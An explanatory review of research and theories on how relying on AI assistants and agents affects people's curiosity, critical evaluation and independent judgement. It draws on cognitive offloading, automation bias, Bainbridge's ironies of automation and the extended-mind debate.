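# How automated assistance affects human curiosity, critical evaluation and independent judgement

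## What it means to hand thinking to a machine

People have long used tally marks, written lists, maps, calculators and search engines to spare themselves mental work. AI assistants, programs that answer questions and write text in ordinary language, have widened the range of work that a person can pass on. AI agents widen it further by carrying out tasks over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little or no instruction between steps. Psychologists, engineers and education researchers have asked how such help affects the people who use it, especially whether they become less curious, less likely to catch mistakes and less able to judge for themselves. Much of the vocabulary for this question is older than these AI systems and comes from experiments on memory and from studies of pilots and plant operators whose work computers had partly taken over.

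### Four things to hand over

A job applicant is offered a contract that bars her from working for any competitor for twelve months after she leaves. She asks an assistant whether the clause is fair. Depending on how she asks and what the assistant answers, she may hand over remembering, finding information, reasoning or deciding, and each leaves her with different work to do.

If the assistant only remembers, it brings up a list she made last spring of firms she might like to move to. She still has to learn what such clauses usually look like, work out how this one would affect her, and decide. If it also finds information, it fetches the local law and some comparable contracts, which saves her the search, but she still has to read the results and consider what the search missed.

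Handing over the reasoning is a bigger step. Suppose the assistant points out that the contract never defines "competitor", so the ban could cover most of her industry, and that a year is long for a junior post. She is now checking an argument rather than building one. She can test each step it contains, but if it omits something, such as whether the employer must pay her during the ban, she will notice only if she has thought about the matter herself.

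The assistant may also decide for her, telling her that the clause is unfair and that she should ask the employer to remove it. She can then accept or reject that decision. Her question is partly about law and custom, but the answer also depends on how much she wants this job and how badly a year outside her field would hurt, which only she can weigh.

In practice, people tend to hand over the four together. When she asks "Is this fair?", she hands over the finding, the reasoning and the deciding at once, whether or not she means to. Researchers categorise what people hand over in different ways. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* lists perception, memory, mental arithmetic, navigation, spatial reasoning and problem solving among the things people pass to the outside world, while *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* distinguishes handing over memory from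 handing over judgement.

### When offloading pays

The general name for this is cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defined it as physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that the task is less mentally demanding. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. In the broader sense that suits AI, offloading means using anything outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an assistant, to reduce the mental work of a task.

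Whether it pays is partly a matter of arithmetic, and Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describe an experiment that makes the arithmetic explicit. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, while remembering that a few of the circles belong at a different edge. They can rely on memory, which typically gets 50–60% of these special circles right, or set themselves reminders by moving the circles early, which gets 90–100% right. Before each trial they choose between full points using memory and fewer points using reminders. Write p for a person's accuracy unaided and v for the points an unaided success earns, and q and w for the same two quantities with reminders. Reminders pay when

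q × w > p × v.

Someone who remembers 55% of items and earns 10 points for each can expect an average of 5.5 points per item from memory. If reminders never fail, memory is the better choice when each reminded item earns 5 points, but reminders are better when it earns 6.

People do not follow this rule exactly. Gilbert and colleagues report that participants consistently set more reminders than would maximise their points, and that each person's bias is stable over time. Confidence explains some of this bias. In one experiment, people's estimates of their own memory were unrelated to their actual accuracy (r = −0.01) but still predicted how often they used reminders. So people offload partly because of beliefs about their own memory, which can be wrong. However, the task takes only a few seconds and the stakes are small, and avoiding effort is a reasonable motive for setting a reminder even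 when doing so loses half a point.

Reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in experiments, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, though setting them takes time and effort. Relying on external memory also has less obvious drawbacks. In the experiments of *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people rarely noticed when someone had tampered with the information they had stored outside their heads, and they often "remembered" items that the experimenters had inserted. Looking things up can also become a habit. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes a study in which people first answered hard trivia questions, some with a search engine and some without. When easier questions followed, 30% of those who had searched did not try to answer a single one from memory.

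The rule above also considers only one occasion. It treats p, the person's unaided accuracy, as fixed. If handing over the task today lowers p next year, the rule can favour using the assistant every time and still leave the applicant worse off when she has to read a contract alone.

### Two errors from the cockpit

A separate line of research began with aircraft. By the 1990s, flight computers were working out fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied what pilots did when the computers were wrong. They used "automation bias" to mean errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). More loosely, it is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag.

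Handing thinking to a machine produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt. An applicant reads in the assistant's reply that a twelve-month ban is standard and signs the contract, although the government page open in her other window gives six months as the legal limit. An omission error is missing a problem because no prompt came. The applicant also misses a clause about repaying training costs because the assistant didn't flag it.

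In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and also gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

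Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. Skitka points out that their accuracy almost exactly matched the aid's, which was 88%. The aid raised their scores on ordinary events but lowered them on events where they needed to think for themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the lower scores on those events as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Whether the overall gain justifies the rare errors depends on how serious those errors are, which an average score does not show.

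The students' errors do not seem to have come from overestimating the aid. When asked afterwards, they guessed that it had flagged about 81% of events, when it had flagged 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, it did not help to have them work in pairs, tell them they must verify each prompt, or show the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

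Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which is a failure to monitor. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions for complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, she checks it less often than she should, and performance suffers as a result. A complacent applicant does not open the government page. An applicant who does open it may still show automation bias if she reads the figure of six months and decides that the assistant must know better, or looks at the figure without taking it in. The two overlap heavily in omission errors, and researchers do not always distinguish them.

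Overreliance means following a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants, especially when the advice is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so neither trusting nor distrusting everything qualifies. "Cognitive surrender", a newer term from Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Some designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes users think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first.

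### Bainbridge's argument

Skitka's students made their errors within an hour, but *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is about what happens over years. It focuses on control rooms in chemical and power plants, with some examples from flying, and its argument is roughly as follows.

1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice this means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
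2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. After enough time spent watching, an experienced operator is an inexperienced one.
3. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, often in an unusual way. The operator therefore needs more skill than the routine work ever demanded, and has less.
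4. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build one up. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such time.
5. Watching does not fill the gap. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

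Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually and still relied on those skills, which their successors would have no chance to acquire. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, so the term does not cover newcomers who never build the ability. A test of unaided skill on a single day cannot distinguish people who lost the ability from people who never had it.

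A further difficulty, unrelated to practice, arises when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An applicant who consults an assistant because she does not understand employment law has much the same difficulty checking its answer.

Bainbridge's argument comes from a brief paper supported by scattered studies, and it applies only where a person is still needed. Where a process can be stopped safely and cheaply, she recommended automatic shutdown rather than relying on an operator. How far her argument applies therefore depends largely on whether people will have to work without the machine, or overrule it, often enough for their skill to matter. The problem has lasted in plants and aircraft. Strauch revisited Bainbridge's ironies more than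 three decades later, in his own *Ironies of Automation* (2017), and judged them still unresolved.

### What might be lost, and how to measure it

People fear losing curiosity, critical evaluation and independent judgement, but a person can have one of these without another. The applicant might become fascinated by employment law and still accept a wrong answer about it, or be good at spotting flaws in an assistant's analysis but unable to write one.

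Epistemic curiosity is the desire to know something for its own sake. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* describes it as both a trait that differs between people and a passing state, with definitions ranging from a longing to explore the unknown to a drive to solve problems without much reward. One influential model treats curiosity as a response to noticing a gap in one's knowledge. Questionnaires such as the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory ask people how far they seek out new knowledge and welcome the unpredictable, though *Boredom and curiosity* warns that the answers reflect respondents' own biases. The alternative is to watch what people choose to explore. The behavioural measures in *Capturing, clarifying, and consolidating the curiosity-creativity connection* are the questions people ask and how they forage for information. The applicant would show curiosity by reading on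 once she has her answer.

Critical evaluation means checking a claim or a piece of work against reasons, evidence and other sources before accepting it. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) adapt Robert Ennis's older definition of critical thinking as reflective thinking about what to believe or do. They distinguish verification, such as looking up a cited reference or asking an expert, from reflective judgement, which is recognising uncertainty and weighing evidence and alternatives where no single answer is clearly right. The usual behavioural measure is the number of planted errors that people catch. Because someone who rejects everything would catch every error, researchers also need to measure how often people reject correct advice.

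Independent judgement is the ability and readiness to reach one's own conclusion, including the conclusion that one does not know. Researchers measure the ability by taking the help away. Gilbert and colleagues' reminder experiments do this on a small scale, with some trials in which participants must rely on memory alone. Readiness is harder to measure. One sign is willingness to answer "I don't know" when the available information is inconclusive, but this measure needs a check because someone who gives that answer to every question is not exercising judgement either.

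People also differ, before they ever use an assistant, in how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, a measured personality trait called need for cognition. If people low in this trait are quicker to hand thinking to an assistant, heavy users will look like weaker thinkers in a survey even if the assistant has had no effect on them.

### What people report and what they do

Asking people about their thinking is easier than testing it, but their answers often do not match the test results. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

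Measures that seem related often agree only weakly, even in calmer settings. In *Curiosity for information predicts wellbeing mediated by loneliness during COVID-19 pandemic*, people's scores on a curiosity questionnaire correlated at only 0.25 with their motivation to seek information about themselves, and showed no significant relation to seeking information about others. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that performance on a laboratory test of self-control was largely independent of people's self-reports. It discusses two reasons: a task captures a few minutes of behaviour while a questionnaire averages over weeks or more, and psychologists designed many tasks to bring out differences between conditions, so those tasks are poor at distinguishing one person from another.

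Questionnaires are sometimes a better measure than tasks. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of pupils at low-income schools in France, questionnaires predicted behaviour and school results better than a behavioural task did, and the ones that teachers filled in did best. One explanation is that tasks show what people can do at their best, while questionnaires show what they typically do. An error-spotting test shows whether the applicant can find a flaw in a contract analysis when asked to look, but it is less informative about whether she looks on an ordinary evening.

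*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, only 21 of which dealt with AI. It found that those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. When users in such a study report that they think less than they used to, that is evidence of what they believe about their thinking, though they may be right.

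### How assistants and agents differ from earlier tools

A calculator performs an operation that its user has already chosen. She has to know that the problem calls for division, and she can redo the calculation by hand. A classic search engine does more, but it returns a list of named sources, and the user picks among them, reads them and draws the conclusion. Žnidarič and colleagues single out AI because it can do so much of the research, writing, coding and reasoning itself. They note that research on older digital technology mostly concerned attention and memory, whereas studies of AI mostly concern critical thinking and creativity.

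Checking an assistant's answer is different too. Lau and colleagues observe that people ordinarily evaluate a claim by examining its premises, its evidence and the steps between them, and that users cannot inspect the process that produced an AI's answer. Readers also take fluent prose as a sign that the content is sound, but an assistant's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. The applicant can ask for reasons and a link to the statute, and she can open the link. The reasons, however, come from the same source as the answer and need the same checking. She can also tell an assistant to question her or to argue the employer's case against her, which she could not do with a calculator.

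With an agent, the applicant need not see the reasoning at all. She tells it to sort out the contract, and it reads the document, compares it with others, writes to the employer and comes back with a revised clause. Engineers describe such arrangements by level of automation, meaning how much the system does before a person has a say. *AI and the ironies of automation* connects this to Bainbridge, since agents do the work while a human operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge's operators had alarms, and gauges with a normal range. The applicant has no comparable warning when an agent misreads a clause, and she might not learn of the mistake until her former employer's lawyer contacts her.

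## Three views of what assistance does to a thinker

Suppose the applicant keeps using an assistant for every contract, letter and hard question for the next five years. Writers disagree about how this will affect her. Some expect her own abilities to decline. Others think she will simply be thinking with a new tool, as people always have. A third group says the result depends on whether the assistant replaces her own attempts or supports them. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and several of the researchers below give arguments for more than one.

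### Erosion: losing the effort and the signal

The case for erosion runs roughly as follows.

1. Skill depends on practice, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators.
2. When an assistant supplies finished answers, its users no longer practise.
3. People think hard mainly when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction or a feeling of being stuck.
4. A fluent, confident answer removes that prompt along with the work.
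5. Users therefore lose skill without noticing. With less skill they are worse at recognising a bad answer, which makes them more likely to accept the next one.

The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defend the first two steps in *Is AI making us stupid?* They think it almost certain that people who hand their practice to an AI will learn the skill less well, and they expect people who already have a skill to lose some of it if they stop using it. *The Memory Paradox*, as Duggan describes it in *The ‘stupidogenic society’*, makes a similar argument about knowledge. It warns that tools like ChatGPT cut short the recalling, correcting and organising through which people form lasting memories. Psychologists call the resulting organised knowledge a schema. Someone who has read forty employment contracts has a schema for them, and notices at once when a ban on working for competitors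 comes with no payment attached. According to the magazine *Policy Options*, Barbara Oakley, who co-wrote that paper, and her colleagues also argue that people need prior knowledge to use AI well.

Steps 3 and 4 draw on the psychology of reasoning. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On a common account, System 1 responds first, and System 2 starts only when the person detects a conflict or feels unsure. The applicant glances at the twelve-month ban and thinks it looks normal. Then she notices that nobody has defined "competitor" and starts to work out which firms the word might cover.

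Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, by which they mean reasoning that takes place in an artificial system outside the brain. They give it four defining properties. It is external and automated, it is data-driven (so gaps in the training data become gaps in its answers), and it is dynamic, meaning that it responds to the user as the exchange goes on. They call the result Tri-System Theory. Much of its content is a set of routes by which a person can get from a question to a response:

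| Route | Order of processing | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | Feels that a year is too long and objects |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Notices the undefined word and works out what it covers |
| Cognitive offloading | Systems 1 and 2, then System 3, then back to her own reasoning | Asks for a list of firms the clause might cover, then weighs the list herself |
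| Cognitive surrender | System 1 briefly, then System 3 | Feels unsure, asks whether the clause is fair, and adopts the answer as her opinion |
| Autopilot | System 3 | Pastes in the contract and forwards the reply without thinking about either |
| Hybrid routes | Mixed | Checks the answer against the statute before adopting it, or overrules it |

She consults the assistant in both offloading and surrender. In offloading, she gives the assistant part of the task and uses the result in a judgement she is still making. In surrender, she stops deliberating and adopts the assistant's completed judgement. Either can happen with a task of any size. She could offload a long piece of legal research and still judge the clause herself, or surrender on a single yes-or-no question.

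An observer cannot see the difference directly, because an applicant who thinks hard about a wrong answer and accepts it sends the same email as one who accepts it without thinking. Shaw and Nave therefore look for indirect signs. People who surrender should give shorter justifications, feel confident even when they are wrong, and rarely overrule the assistant. They expect surrender to be more common under time pressure, on complex tasks, and among people who know little about the subject or trust AI a great deal. They tested the idea in experiments with a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers.

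They also accept that surrender can be sensible, since deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself may be the best policy. Their theory is mostly about single occasions. It implies erosion only if repeated surrender also lowers a person's ability or willingness to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest that this could happen because instant answers teach people to expect them, so users miss out on working through a difficulty and give up sooner when they next meet one alone.

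### Extension: thinking has always used tools

The rival tradition starts with a philosophical question about where thinking takes place. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, approach it through the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head but only about 300 on the screen with a button, including the time to select the button. Players use the button both to put a shape in place and to find out whether it will fit.

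Clark and Chalmers compare a player who presses a button to rotate shapes with one whose brain implant rotates them just as quickly. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers question why the button should be treated differently, when the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. They argue that when part of the world does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

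Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief with two characters. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

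The obvious objections concern reliability. Someone could take the notebook, and Otto cannot read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory also fails her when she is asleep or drunk, and that a surgeon could tamper with it. All either of them needs is for the information to be there when it is wanted. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- He consistently consults the notebook when it is relevant.
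- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They regard the last as open to dispute, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

This argument changes what a test of unaided ability means. Clark and Chalmers expect losing an external part of the system to reduce a person's competence, just as losing part of the brain would. Otto will do badly at finding museums without his notebook. That shows how much the notebook contributes, and it would be odd to conclude that writing things down had damaged him.

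Clark applied the idea to generative AI in 2025. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* quotes him as writing that the brain "is unconcerned about where and how things get done". He argued that it specialises in learning to use whatever its surroundings offer. According to Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, he does not regard this as good or bad in itself, but he worries about people who depend on online services that a power cut or cyberattack could take away. He also advises users to treat an AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails", and to think about a subject before they consult it. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he calls such habits "extended cognitive hygiene". Otto did not need them with his notebook because he had written the entries himself.

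### Plato, calculators and the Google effect

People who favour the extension view often point out that earlier alarms came to little. The oldest they cite is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The inventor, Theuth, promises the king of Egypt that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. The king, Thamus, replies that people will stop practising their memory and will have only a means of reminding themselves. He says they will have "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", in the translation at Perseus, an online library of classical texts (Perseids, 1914).

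Thamus's argument is close to the modern erosion argument. Both warn that people will practise less, lose ability and think they know more than they do. Yet Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, observe that hardly anyone now thinks literacy has diminished human cognition. Thamus may have been right that readers would memorise less, but he may have been wrong to infer that they would also be less wise, because writing let them compare arguments and build on more work than one person could remember.

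Scholars disagree about whether Plato, who put the king's criticism of writing into writing, shared it. An essay from the Templeton Foundation follows the philosopher David Roochnik, who argues that Plato took the criticism seriously but believed his dialogues could overcome the limits of writing. In the Humanist Discussion Group's *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*, Charles Ess calls it "deeply mistaken" to use the story as an example of moral panic. Fortune (2026) applies to AI a 1968 essay in which Jacques Derrida focused on *pharmakon*, the Greek word for what Theuth offers, which can mean either a remedy or a poison. Derrida argued that we cannot settle on one meaning, since a tool that preserves thought can also displace the ability it was meant to support.

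The evidence on later tools is mixed, though much of it favours the optimists. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used everyday technology. That may be partly because people give up their devices when their cognition begins to decline. Habitual users of satellite navigation, however, had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

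The best-known finding about computers and memory is the "Google effect", which Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011. People who expected to be able to look information up later were less likely to remember it, though they usually remembered how to find it. Someone worried about erosion could see this as forgetting, while Clark might say it is sensible not to memorize what is easy to get elsewhere.

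However, Margondai and colleagues report that parts of this famous finding have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, a coordinated attempt to repeat published experiments. They cite the finding only as part of the history of the subject, which seems right. Even so, Cash and colleagues find considerable evidence from other experiments on offloading that people who can store material externally while learning it are less likely to recall it later, partly because they put less effort into learning it.

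### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues also expect people to lose skills that they hand over entirely, but think basic cognitive abilities may prove more resilient. Skills are learned behaviours that help a person do a particular kind of task well, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. Basic cognitive abilities are the general capacities that skills depend on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention.

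Their main argument draws on research on brain training. People who practise a memory task get better at it, but the improvement rarely spreads to other tasks. A 2022 review concluded that such gains seem to come mainly from using existing capacity more efficiently rather than from increasing it. If months of practice barely increase a person's working memory, handing some work to an assistant may not reduce it much either.

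This inference is reasonable but not certain, because an ability could be hard to raise above its normal level and still fall when people stop using it. Cash and colleagues themselves mention that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what years of offloading might do, particularly if it starts in early childhood.

Even if they are right, that may not comfort the applicant much. She can have an intact working memory and still not know that an employer usually has to pay for a ban on competing work. Reading a contract critically is largely a skill, and it depends on knowledge of contracts. Curiosity is closer to a disposition, a tendency to want certain things, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the distinction. Cash and colleagues' open questions include how AI affects people's dispositions towards thinking and their ability to monitor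 their own thinking.

### Conditional: what does the help replace?

Cash and colleagues do not think that losing skills is inevitable, because people can use the same AI in very different ways. They imagine a student with a maths problem. She can have the AI submit an answer for her, go over a solution it has produced, ask it to explain the solution as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. These uses leave her with very different amounts of mathematics to do.

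The conditional view depends on the difference between performance, which is how well someone does now with whatever help is available, and learning, which is the lasting change that shows up later without the help. Conditions that improve one can harm the other, and people who judge by how smoothly the work is going will often choose conditions that are worse for learning.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's 1992 theory of forgetting offers an explanation. They proposed that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall the memory at the moment, and it falls with disuse. Storage strength is how well she has learned it for the long term. Recalling something increases its storage strength, especially when recalling it is hard. So a student who struggles on Thursday to remember a method she learned on Monday gains more than one who repeats it five minutes after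 the lesson, though the second student makes fewer mistakes.

Robert Bjork called obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties". Examples are spreading practice over several days, testing oneself instead of rereading, and mixing different types of problem. They slow people down and make them feel less competent during practice, but they improve later recall. A difficulty is only desirable if the learner can overcome it, so a beginner learns little from spending an hour on a contract they can't understand.

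Scaffolding is the way a good tutor helps with a task slightly beyond the learner. The tutor takes over the parts the learner cannot yet manage and leaves her the rest. As she improves, the tutor does less, until she is doing the whole task alone. A scaffolding assistant might ask the applicant which clauses worry her before it comments on any. If she has missed the training-cost clause, it could direct her to that page without saying what is wrong. With her next contract, it might say nothing until she has finished. Desirable difficulties make the work harder and scaffolding makes it easier, but both are meant to keep the learner working on something she can only just do.

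Liu and colleagues illustrate the point with a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. After a few rounds, the mentor realises that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and stops to talk about it. The researchers argue that good collaborators sometimes decline to help because they care how the other person develops. Current AI systems answer almost everything immediately and refuse only for safety reasons.

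The timing of a user's own attempt may matter as much as whether she makes one. Frankel reports that Michael Gerlich, who studies AI use and critical thinking, warns of anchoring, in which the first information people receive strongly influences what they think afterwards. Someone who reads an AI's answer first may end up close to its position even if she then evaluates it carefully. Gerlich suggests that a student writing about the harm done by the French Revolution should ask for facts about several revolutions, form her own interpretation, and only then ask the AI what that interpretation leaves out. Clark's advice to think first has the same rationale.

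The conditional view is easy to agree with, which is partly a weakness. If users get worse, its supporters can say afterwards that the AI must have been replacing the users' efforts, and if users improve, that it must have been supporting them. The view is worth testing only if its supporters specify in advance which uses will do harm. For example, they can predict that people randomly assigned to receive hints should later do better on their own than people assigned to receive answers.

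The conditional view could also be correct in principle but offer little reassurance in practice. Gerlich found that most people who used generative AI without guidance handed the work over to it, even those who prided themselves on their critical thinking. Time (2026) raises the concern that experts and people who enjoy effortful thinking may manage to treat AI as a "thought partner" while others do not. If most people ask for answers most of the time, someone who holds the conditional view should expect much the same outcome as someone who fears erosion.

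Whether assistance replaces or supports a person's thinking also depends on the ability in question. When the assistant analyses the contract, it replaces the applicant's reading but may support her negotiating, since she arrives at the meeting with better arguments. Whether that is a good trade depends on which of the two skills she wants.

### Does Otto's notebook cover an assistant?

Being wrong does not by itself exclude an assistant from the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto whose notebook wrongly gives the museum's address as 51st Street. They say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks to the wrong place. On their account, an error in the tool becomes an error in the person's beliefs. The extended-mind thesis is therefore about where thinking happens, not how good it is.

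The requirement that Otto automatically endorses what he reads is a harder problem. Margondai and colleagues point out that a careful user of a language model should not do this, because such models make mistakes and signal uncertainty poorly. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". If the applicant follows Clark's advice and treats the assistant as an unreliable colleague, her use of it fails one of the tests that made Otto's case clear. If she endorses its answers automatically, her use passes that test, but she is doing roughly what Shaw and Nave call surrender. The answers also usually fail the remaining test, past endorsement, because the assistant has just composed them and she has never seen them before.

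Clark and Chalmers anticipated some of this. They doubted that the internet of 1998 would qualify as part of most people's minds, except for users who were unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. A defender can also drop the requirement of automatic endorsement, as Margondai and colleagues do when they favor José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender". However, Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that the extended ability may waste away, that the user may become dependent, and that someone may manipulate the user through the tool. People who adopt this version of the extension view therefore accept that much of what the erosion camp fears is a real risk.

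A separate difficulty is that an assistant reasons. Clark and Chalmers accepted in principle that a mind could extend into other thinkers, and suggested that a spouse, an accountant or a collaborator could hold some of one's beliefs. But in later work quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark held that the biological organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of the extended system. This is plainly true of Otto, who decides what to write down and when to look it up, but less obviously true of an applicant who types one line and receives a four-page analysis.

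Philosophers have started to look for better descriptions of this case. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for creation that lies between a person's own intended, self-directed work and the contribution of an external process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model connected to a database of Clark's writings has an extended mind of its own. One of their doubts, which they call the agency problem, is that Otto chooses to open his notebook, whereas separate software retrieves the passages and supplies them to the model. A person whose AI agent searches, decides and acts without consulting her is in a somewhat similar position, because she does not start the individual steps that are supposed to be part of her thinking.

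*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces an older objection to early responses by Frederick Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert. The objection is that a tool may constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The paper does not try to settle the dispute, and for most practical purposes nobody needs to. Both sides predict that the applicant will do worse when the assistant is unavailable, but they disagree about how much that matters. Clark's argument is persuasive where the tool is reliable and always available. When a tool makes mistakes, its user faces Bainbridge's problem of checking work that she may not be able to do herself.

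### Does the erosion argument condemn books and colleagues?

A textbook spares its readers the effort of discovering calculus for themselves, and a colleague who knows employment law can tell the applicant in two minutes what would take her a weekend to find out. If people lost ability whenever someone else did the hard part, this kind of help would make people less capable. Education consists largely of contact with books and with people who know more, so the argument must be wrong, at least in its simplest form.

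Its defenders can reply that generative AI, unlike earlier tools, composes the thoughts themselves and adapts to the user. Margondai and colleagues regard this as a principled reason to expect a different outcome, but describe it as a hypothesis with early and limited support. A textbook also contains composed thought, but its author did not write it to answer one reader's question. The reader has to find the relevant chapter and apply it to her own case, and much of the practice comes from doing this.

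Colleagues answer the exact question too, but they get tired, ask what one has tried, and expect favours in return. *Time* argues that AI differs from every earlier relationship with tools or people because it offers broad knowledge and endless attention while asking for nothing except data. That may overstate the contrast, since some people have always had servants, secretaries and junior staff to think for them on demand. A manager whose staff have drafted her letters for twenty years may well write worse letters than she used to. The erosion argument applies to her too, which seems right.

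The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. People lose practice when help is complete, takes almost no effort to get, and arrives before they have tried anything themselves, but outside help is not harmful in itself. This version of the erosion view is much closer to the conditional view, and the two differ mainly on how often ordinary use of AI meets all three conditions.

Shaw and Nave's theory needs a similar qualification. A patient who accepts her doctor's diagnosis without checking it has adopted someone else's judgement with minimal scrutiny. The doctor is not part of System 3, which Shaw and Nave define as automated, but the patient's deference looks much like an AI user's. Her deference is reasonable because doctors have training, reputations and legal duties, which give her some grounds for trust even though she cannot assess the diagnosis. The important question about surrender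 is therefore whether users have comparable grounds for trusting an AI's answer, and whether they notice when those grounds are missing.

### Where the views part

The disagreements that evidence or argument could help to settle are these.

1. Do people do worse alone after being helped? The erosion view predicts a general decline in the skills people hand over. On the conditional view, the decline should appear mainly where the AI did the practice. Supporters of the extension view can accept a decline and still deny that the person with her tools is worse off.
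2. Do people notice when the machine is wrong? Shaw and Nave expect fluent answers to suppress the doubt that leads people to check. Clark's version of extension works only if users keep checking anyway. If the conditional view is right, people who form an opinion first should catch more mistakes.
3. Do ready answers reduce curiosity? An answer can end a search that would have led somewhere interesting, or it can give the user enough knowledge to see what to ask next. None of the three views has a well-developed theory of which will happen.
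4. How far should people stay involved when agents act? If competence belongs to the person and her tools together, she may reasonably leave many steps to an agent. Those who fear erosion see her becoming one of Bainbridge's operators, expected to take over work that she no longer practises.
5. Can designers keep people thinking, and at what cost? This matters most to the conditional view, which loses much of its practical value if nobody can build an assistant that supports people's efforts and that they are also willing to use.
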